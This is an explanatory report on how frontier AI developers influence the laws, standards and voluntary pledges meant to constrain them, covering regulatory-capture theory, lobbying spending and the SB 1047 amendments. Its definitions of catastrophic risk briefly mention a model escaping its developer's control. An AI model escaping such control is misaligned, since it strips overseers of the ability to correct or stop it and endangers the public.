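# How far frontier AI developers shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them

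## The rules on frontier AI, and what it means for a company to shape them

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). From January 2028 the Act requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a policy on how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own policy, and outside auditors check each year whether the company has followed it, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026).

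A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Statutes, technical standards, agreements with governments and the companies' own policies limit what these companies may do. The companies help to write many of these rules by commenting on drafts, lobbying legislators and sending engineers to standards committees, and they write their safety policies themselves. How far the public can rely on a rule for safety therefore depends partly on who controls its text and enforcement.

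### The layers of rules in December 2026

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in effect so far. That law, SB 53, was the first to be enacted, in September 2025, and has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. At first, SB 315 mainly requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The duties to publish and follow a safety policy and to undergo an audit begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

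All three laws follow the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

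The European Union AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A few weeks earlier, the EU had published a Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

The White House has two voluntary schemes. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before they release a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Officials met the deadline but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of commitments called the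 White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Technical standards describe how to do something, such as assess a risk or test a product, in enough detail that different organisations can do it the same way. Committees write them, and companies supply many of the members. A standard is usually optional until a law refers to it. In the EU, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. California's *SB 53* is looser, requiring a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its safety policy.

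The next layer is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. California now requires large developers to have one, and New York and Illinois soon will, but developers still choose most of what goes into it.

Finally, general law such as negligence, product liability, contract, fraud, copyright and criminal law also applies, although nobody wrote it with AI in mind. It matters a good deal to people harmed by a model. SB 315, for instance, gives private citizens no right to sue, so an injured person in Illinois would have to sue under general law.

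### Fixed and authored constraints

A fixed constraint is a rule whose content and enforcement a developer cannot change within the period it is planning for. An authored constraint is a rule whose text a developer wrote, materially edited or can revise. A rule can be both. If a company's lawyers redraft a clause in a bill and the legislature passes the bill, the company has authored the clause but may still be unable to change it for years.

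Under the first definition, whether a developer can treat a rule as fixed depends largely on the planning period. A developer that intends to release a model in February 2027 can treat SB 53 as fixed, since the law is in force and legislatures seldom repeal a statute in two months. The same developer has less reason to treat the Illinois audit of 2028 as fixed, because Congress could override state law before then (preemption). According to Latham & Watkins, SB 315 also lets a developer comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent. A company that helped write the federal document would therefore have helped shape its own obligations in Illinois.

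Enforcement belongs in the definition because a rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. Kwon and Casper give several examples in which the legislature has set a duty but left part of its meaning to the company. Under the EU rules, a provider must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the provider decides which changes are material to its safety case. The California and New York laws cover models that a company uses "extensively" inside its own business, but neither law defines that word or includes an independent mechanism for verifying what a developer reports about such use.

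Economists call a quantity exogenous if forces outside the model determine it, and endogenous if the actors in the model help to determine it. Real rules are partly endogenous, because companies can change them somewhat, as can voters, rival lobbies, courts and accidents. Compliance officers usually treat regulation as exogenous and work out how to meet whatever rule arrives. Suppose that a rule of strictness *s* costs a developer *C(s)* to obey, and that the developer spends *x* on trying to change the rule. If *s* stays the same whatever the company spends, the sensible choice is *x* = 0. If *s* falls as *x* rises, the company will want to minimise *x* + *C(s(x))*, so it will keep spending on influence until one more dollar saves only one dollar in compliance.

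Companies can shape a rule through their existing practices as well as through spending. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the accord's steps were things the signatories already did in some form or had previously promised. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If Congress did so, a company practice that had become a pledge would then become law. Codifying existing practice can be reasonable, because legislators know companies can follow the rule and it stops them from quietly dropping the practice later. But the practice began as something companies were willing to do anyway, so it may fall well short of what the risk calls for.

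### Participation, influence and capture

Participation, influence and regulatory capture are different things. A company participates when it helps make a rule, for example by commenting on a draft or lending an expert. It has influence when its actions change the resulting rule. Regulatory capture is a process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

The case for developers taking part in AI rulemaking is strong. They have the models, the test results and most of the people who know how to run the tests, and a regulator who has never examined a frontier model is likely to write a poor rule about one. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. A company that persuades a legislator to correct an unworkable definition may also improve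 the law. The worry is that the same expertise lets a company choose what the regulator sees. Kwon and Casper note that outsiders learn about models in internal use only when companies decide to disclose the information.

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence on policymakers that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. This excludes bad rules that industry had no hand in and good rules that it lobbied for. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly in the United States and none then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think US policy amounted to capture at that time, although many were uneasy about the amount of industry influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic account established firms welcome strict rules because such rules keep out newcomers. The sample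 is small and the interviews predate all three state laws, so they are better evidence of what capture might look like than of whether it has since happened.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), proposed a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should supply:

- a defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could dispute it;
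- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

The test requires more than the common observation that a company wanted an outcome and got it, because the legislator may already have wanted the same thing, or another group may have pushed harder. Even defining the public interest is difficult. When Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up nearly as often, and several of the goals, such as innovation and accountability, can conflict.

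The White House testing framework shows how much evidence a charge of capture requires. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave officials feedback on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reports that the final version covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. A critic could reasonably argue that the public interest requires testing every highly capable model, open or closed, against clear criteria. But the critic would need to compare the draft with the final text to show that the framework had shifted away from that interest, and would need to know what the three companies asked for to show that they caused the shift. The White House has kept the relevant documents private. The exclusion of open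 models also does not obviously favour these companies, since their leading products are closed and therefore subject to testing. The evidence shows that the companies participated but not whether they had influence, so a charge of capture would be premature.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

Since capture is so hard to prove, it is useful to have questions that one can answer from public documents, without reading anyone's motives. Five of them cover most of what decides whether a developer can treat a rule as fixed:

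1. Who wrote the text?
2. Who can change it, and how fast?
3. Who measures compliance?
4. Who can punish a breach?
5. What does it cost the developer to leave, whether by withdrawing from an agreement or by giving up a market?

In the approval of new medicines in the United States, the industry is closely involved, yet no single company can do much to change the rules. Congress wrote the statute, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the detailed regulations. Changing them takes an act of Congress or a formal rule-making with public comment, which often lasts years. The company designs, pays for and runs the clinical trials, so it controls much of the measurement. However, it must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper point out, and the agency's reviewers decide whether the results are good enough. The FDA can refuse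 approval, and the Justice Department can prosecute. A company can avoid the rules only by not selling the drug in the United States. Drug makers do shape the system at the edges, since every five years they negotiate with the FDA over the fees they pay and the review times the agency aims for in return, but a company with a drug in trials still needs approval.

The answers are more mixed for SB 315. The legislature wrote the duty and the list of topics a framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer chooses and pays an independent auditor to measure compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer may restrict how the auditor takes notes or copies material, which protects trade secrets but could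 make the audit less thorough if the restrictions were strict enough. Only the Illinois Attorney General can punish a breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, with revenue just above $500 million, and are trivial for the largest developers.

A developer could leave Illinois's rules only by ceasing to develop, deploy and operate frontier models in the state, which would be a serious loss for a company that sells to the whole country. Leaving the White House accord would be much easier. President Trump called it "morally binding," but a signatory that left would break no law, though it would face the administration's displeasure and bad press.

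## Economic theories of why regulated firms get the rules they want

A regulated industry has far fewer votes than the public, and often less at stake in total. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why industries still get many of the rules they want. Most of their work concerns airlines, railroads and tariffs. Applied to AI, their theories lead to different predictions about whether developers will seek weak or strict rules, and how much their influence depends on money.

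### Why small groups beat large ones

The economist Mancur Olson gave the basic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable rule benefits every member of the group that wins it, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The problem is mild among five companies with a lot at stake and severe among millions of people. Suppose that weakening a safety rule would save five developers $200 million each and expose 100 million people to extra risk that costs them $20 each. The public would lose $2 billion and the developers would gain only $1 billion. But hardly anyone would read a bill to save $20, while each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbying for the change.

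Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that to predict a political outcome, one should weigh the interest groups on each side and pay less attention to opinion polls. A group's weight depends on how many voters work in its firms and supply chain, where those voters live, how much the public sympathizes with it, and how much money it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of money but few voters, since they employ far fewer people than, say, the car industry.

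George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, based his theory of regulation on Olson's idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do (ProMarket, 2021). *The theory of economic regulation*, which he published in 1971, argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might ask of it: cash, limits on new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products, and price-fixing. Limits on competitors are often better for an industry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. In return, an industry gives a political party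 votes and resources. Politicians have reason to grant these favours, because each industry they refuse becomes a determined enemy, while most voters never notice the refusal.

Stigler's best evidence in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" concerns trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads by the early 1930s. Every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. State limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances (for which trucks were a weaker rival), and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But heavy trucks damage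 poor roads, so a state acting purely in the public interest would also have set tighter limits where roads were bad. The evidence suggests mixed motives more than it suggests that industries simply acquire their rules. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article became the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

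In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, put Stigler's argument into mathematical form and made it less absolute. He argued that favours to an industry provoke opposition from the people who pay for them, and that quieting this opposition uses up resources. This limits both how large the winning group can be and how much it can take. A politician who wants to stay in office will therefore choose a policy somewhere between what the industry wants and what its opponents want. In AI policy, this would mean that developers get bills softened more often than they get them blocked.

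### Information, rivals and allies

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole asked what happens when the regulator depends on the firm for information. Their model includes Congress, an agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, Congress does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. A firm with low costs earns extra profit if Congress thinks they are high, so it is willing to reward the agency for keeping quiet. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reveals, or by designing rules that leave the firm less to gain from secrecy, though this makes the rules less efficient. Because the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it, an interest group has the most power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant.

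A company doesn't need to reward regulators for favorable rules if they don't know enough to write stricter ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes two gaps in what officials know about AI. Agencies may lack technical staff, and Dickinson cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise." Even expert staff may not know how people use a model in practice or how a company weighs one risk against another, because much of that knowledge exists only inside the company.

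Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm may also want a stricter rule, if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more than its own. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $3 to the costs of its smaller rivals. If the market price then rises by $2, the large firm earns $1 more on each unit, and may also gain customers. Costs that are the same for every firm weigh more heavily on small ones. A safety audit costing $5 million would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. The railroads in Stigler's example did even better, because truck weight limits cost them nothing.

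A company can rarely ask for such a rule in its own name. Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* is named after two groups that favored American laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do something that also helped the bootleggers. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps identify odd coalitions, but it has no bearing on whether the safety advocates are right. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a safeguard against this is valuable even if some company profits from it.

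Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be wasteful if the aim were to buy or change votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists instead help these allies do more on issues both care about. On their account, legislators are short of time and staff, and lobbyists give them free analysis, draft language and political intelligence. A company could therefore reshape a bill without changing anyone's mind, and a researcher who looked only at votes would miss its influence.

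### A worked model of lobbying

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992; journal version 1994) presents the best-known formal model of paying for policy, using tariffs as its subject. In the model, each organised industry offers the government a schedule of contributions, with a sum for every policy the government might choose. The government values both the contributions and voters' welfare, and picks the policy that gives it the best combination of the two.

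The same reasoning applies to a safety rule. Let *s* be the rule's stringency and *W*(*s*) = 10*s* − 5*s*² its net benefit to society, after subtracting the firm's compliance cost of 4*s*. The government maximises contributions plus *a* times *W*, so *a* measures how much it cares about welfare relative to contributions. Without lobbying, it maximises *W* alone and sets *s* = 1, where the marginal benefit of stringency, 10 − 10*s*, is zero and *W* = 5.

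Now let the firm lobby. It will pay up to 4 for each unit of stringency it avoids, so the government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises *aW*(*s*) − 4*s*. Setting *a*(10 − 10*s*) equal to 4 gives

*s* = 1 − 0.4/*a*.

If *a* = 1, stringency falls to 0.6. If *a* = 4, it falls only to 0.9.

The firm can pay the government less than it saves. When *a* = 1, relaxing the rule from 1 to 0.6 lowers welfare from 5 to 4.2, so a payment of 0.8 is enough to compensate the government, and the firm saves 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Because welfare is nearly flat around its peak, a small step away from the best rule lowers it very little, while the firm saves 4 per unit from the start. Even a conscientious government will therefore relax the rule a little.

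Suppose an organised group, perhaps a well-funded safety charity, gains 3*s* from the rule and lobbies too. With *a* = 1, the government maximises *W*(*s*) − 4*s* + 3*s*, and *s* returns to 0.9. The firm still pays 0.8, now to stop the group from pushing the rule up to 1.3, and the group pays 0.45. Total payments rise from 0.8 to 1.25, even though the rule is closer to the best one. Total spending on lobbying, or by opposing super PACs, is therefore a poor guide to how far a rule has moved.

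The firm may not need to pay. If it convinces the government that compliance costs 8*s* when the true cost is 4*s*, the government subtracts another 4*s* from its estimate of welfare and again chooses 0.6.

| Case (*a* = 1 unless stated) | Stringency *s* | Welfare *W* | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 1.0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Firm lobbies | 0.6 | 4.20 | 0.80 |
| Firm lobbies, *a* = 4 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 0.20 |
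| Firm and opposing group both lobby | 0.9 | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| Only the opposing group lobbies | 1.3 | 4.55 | 0.45 |
| Firm doubles its stated cost, pays nothing | 0.6 | 4.20 | 0 |

In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the original model on American trade barriers and found that the pattern of protection in 1983 fitted its basic predictions. According to Grossman and Helpman (2000) in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, they also estimated that policymakers put a high weight on welfare and that interest groups represented most voters. In the example, both estimates would keep *s* close to 1. But a tariff is easier to assess than an AI safety rule, whose benefit depends on disasters that may never happen.

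Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, objects that the model effectively lets lobbies set the agenda, leaves out the legislative process, and has lobbies offer a price for every possible policy, which real lobbies do not do. The model also treats voters only as part of *W*. When Grossman and Helpman later added elections, they found that parties give more weight to welfare when more voters know about policy and when campaign advertising is less effective. So *a* can change, and a company could try to lower it by paying for advertising.

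Time is also missing, and in AI it may matter more than anything else on this list. In Callander's account, policymakers learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, and meanwhile the industry grows and gains political power. By the time policymakers know what *W* looks like, the industry may be strong enough to stop them from acting on what they have learned.

### What the theories predict for AI

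If a rule costs every developer about the same and gives none an advantage over its rivals, the whole industry wants *s* to be lower. This case most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. We would expect such an industry to lobby through trade associations and argue that rules will slow innovation.

In a divided industry, a large developer that profits when its rivals' costs rise can act like the opposing group in the example. If it lobbies and the smaller firms do not, *s* ends up at 1.3, which is stricter than the public interest requires. Callander expects early leaders to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Newcomers would then copy that approach to avoid being targeted by the leaders, and better methods might go unexplored. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, doubts that large technology companies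 usually want strict rules. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often made clever use of existing rules.

Division could also help the government, because rivals have reason to correct each other's claims. Callander hopes that competing AI firms will reveal private information as they lobby against each other. But he also cites a model he built with a co-author in which more market competition makes it harder for policymakers to learn from firms about harms. Splitting up the industry may therefore weaken its lobby without making firms more candid.

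An ill-informed regulator can write a weak rule even if nobody has paid for one. Lobbying records and campaign accounts would then contain no sign of wrongdoing. It would be more useful to examine the estimates of cost and risk that officials relied on, and who supplied them.

### Does safety regulation serve incumbents?

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) raises the possibility that rules adopted in the name of safety will serve the companies they are meant to restrain. As Dickinson summarises it, AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is rapid, the industry has better information than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson adds that large companies offer their own internal practices to regulators as "best practices," knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to follow them.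 He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as tort and contract. But general law mainly acts after someone has been harmed, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe.

The main reply is that a rule can help an established company and still serve the public. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no rule. They think some weak capture affects most regulation, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. In the worked example, the firm's lobbying leaves society 0.8 worse off, but the rule is still worth 4.2 more than no rule. If a developer used the rule against its rivals, it would have to push *s* above 2 before the public would be better off without the rule. That threshold would be lower if the rule also drove out competitors whose products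 people valued, a loss that *W* does not count separately.

American drug regulation shows both effects. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies bear the cost much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but also led many small banks to close or sell. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman gives both examples in his later work and accepts that such rules may still do good on balance.

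Companies can gain from a rule without the public losing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular field. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the second company alone, the first can invest less in safety and leave the work to the other, and the product may end up less safe than with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. The study's 2025 preprint explains that such rules work as a commitment device, because each company can invest in safety knowing that the other must do so too. The result is theoretical and depends on the regulator knowing where to set the standards, but it means that a developer's support for a safety law is, by itself, weak evidence of capture.

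Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small rivals. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that frontier laws cover large developers rather than particular models. Ball argues that a fixed technical threshold catches more small firms as today's frontier capabilities become ordinary. The revenue threshold in the three state laws already spares small firms the heaviest duties. Such exemptions are common in politics. Stigler found that the smallest American refiners received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest received only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

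The charge is therefore too broad as an objection to safety rules in general, but it may be right about some of them. A critic could make the case against a particular rule by showing that a cheaper version would protect the public equally well and that large developers lobbied for the costlier one. A good place to look for the damage would be a company that passes the revenue threshold but earns a hundredth of what its competitors do.

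### Private regulators as a remedy for capture

Ball cites the risk of capture as a reason to avoid a central AI regulator. He argues that regulators in complex technical fields tend to defer to the firms they oversee, and that this can happen through everyday contact without any corruption. He worries at least as much about capture by other industries. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single powerful agency would give all of them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review certain AI outputs.

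Under his alternative, a government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers choose whether to join a body and which one. Certified developers are protected from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. They lose this protection if they behave recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and they remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. Competition among the private bodies is supposed to keep them inventive and their costs low.

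Developers could capture private bodies too, because a body that depends on developers for its business has a reason to be lenient with them. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If a negligent body loses its licence, every company it has certified loses its legal protection, so a careful developer has reason to avoid a lax body. He also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff may come from industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. He concedes that the system could still become corrupt.

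These safeguards do not solve the problem that Laffont and Tirole described. A private body may hire better engineers than a government agency can, but it still learns about internal models largely from their developers. The legal protection is valuable to the industry, and it would deprive people harmed by misuse of a claim against the developer. Ball also credits much of the idea to a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

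Callander would instead give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes too powerful. He accepts that firms might capture the agency, but thinks it would be better protected than Congress from day-to-day political pressure. Ball's scheme still requires this choice, since his commission is also a government body with the power to grant and revoke licences. It would have to be willing to use that power against very large companies. There are so few frontier developers that revoking one licence could remove legal protection from half the industry at once, and the commission might well hesitate.

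## Lobbying over AI bills: what was spent and what changed in the text

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter, so anyone can look up roughly what a frontier developer pays. It is harder to find out what the developer got in return, because that requires comparing drafts of a bill and identifying who asked for each change. Three state bills have enough of a public record to attempt this: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

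### What the companies spent in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July through September 2026. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

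The older technology companies spend more, but Meta's spending has grown much more slowly. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), up from $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*).

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives company figures for the second quarter of 2026:

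| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, spending $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June, it had spent more than in all of 2025. In the second quarter it lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports.

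These totals are inexact and vary by source. For 2025, Raw Story gives Issue One's figures of $16.62 million for Alphabet and $10.1 million for Microsoft, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's figures of $13.10 million and $9.36 million. The Project On Government Oversight's numbers imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the three amounts in the table add up to only $4.4 million. The most likely explanation is that some counts include subsidiaries or add the fees that outside lobbying firms report. A company with its own lobbyists already includes those fees in its filing, so adding the firms' reports would count the same money twice. Growth rates from a single source are therefore safer to use than dollar amounts from several.

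A company's total also covers every subject it lobbies on. Meta and Google lobby on taxes, privacy and content moderation as well as AI, and the filings do not show how much they spent on each. Bloomberg Government instead added up what lobbyists earned from AI work for clients of all kinds, and reported a total of almost $130 million for 2025 in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

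The company totals largely leave out trade associations because they file their own reports. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than Microsoft with 63 or Meta with 55. A developer can also keep its name off an unpopular argument by leaving it to its trade association.

State lobbying is the more serious gap here because the existing frontier AI laws are state laws. Companies report most of it to state agencies, under rules that differ from state to state. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, reported only $60,000 of federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, when it was also trying to stop an AI bill in Connecticut.

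### Does lobbying work?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the largest study of how money affects lobbying success. It found that money mattered less than the researchers had expected. They identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years. Policy did not change at all on roughly 60% of the issues, and the side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted.

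Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. Rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, which weakens the link between a side's wealth and its success. Existing policy also reflects the power of those who won earlier contests, so a wealthy group may only need to preserve it. The second point applies especially to AI. When California took up SB 1047 in 2024, no American state had a law on frontier AI, so a developer that wanted none could win if nothing passed.

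Business has had more visible success with federal agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared about 30 proposed rules from 1994 to 2001 with the almost 1,700 public comments on them and with the final rules. Agencies tended to move toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted, and the effect grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. The study cannot show whether agencies gave in to pressure or learned something useful. The rules were also mostly routine and attracted little public attention, whereas newspapers covered SB 1047 for months.

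Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) shows why a company might spend heavily on lobbying that rarely changes the outcome. Kang used data on federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, and on the energy industry's lobbying over it, to estimate a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend. Spending had a very small effect on whether a provision became law, but the average return was more than 130% because the provisions were worth so much to the companies. Suppose a provision is worth $1 billion to a company, and $2 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. The expected gain is $5 million, a return of 150%, even though the lobbying will almost certainly make no difference.

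### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

The $7.5 million joint total for the third quarter includes lobbying by both Anthropic and Nvidia, which disagree about exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has argued for tight limits, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued for looser ones. Some of the companies favour more oversight, according to an article by the Project On Government Oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the organisation that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but his description does not fit Anthropic's record on the California bills.

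Some companies hire lobbyists to win government contracts or to find out what is coming, rather than to change a law, according to an article on the site of Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in a single quarter.

Spending also rises when companies feel threatened. Steinhauser attributes the record spending to public demand for regulation. If he is right, a company might spend the most in the years when it is losing, and a researcher who compared spending with outcomes could conclude that lobbying backfires.

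Finally, a company can gain influence without spending much money. The clearest example in frontier AI policy is a letter Anthropic sent to a California senator in July 2024, which required little more than the company's lawyers' time.

### SB 1047: amended for one developer, opposed by another

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By July, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the law, and the attorney general could have sued a careless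 developer before anyone was hurt.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener on July 23 offering to support the bill if he changed it. The company argued that nobody yet knew enough about frontier safety for the state to prescribe good practice. It preferred to let developers write their own plans and face liability if a catastrophe followed, with the quality of the plan counting for or against them in court. The Assembly's appropriations committee adopted a set of amendments in mid-August.

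| Text in July 2024 | Text after the August amendments | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general could seek penalties before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic |
| A new Frontier Model Division | No division, but a nine-member board to set thresholds and issue guidance | Anthropic, which wanted the division gone |
| Developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers must take "reasonable care", judged partly by their safety plan | Anthropic, among others |
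| Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers submit a statement of compliance | Start-up founders and investors |
| People who adapt someone else's model could take on a developer's duties | They do so only if they spend at least $10 million on the adaptation | Open-source developers |

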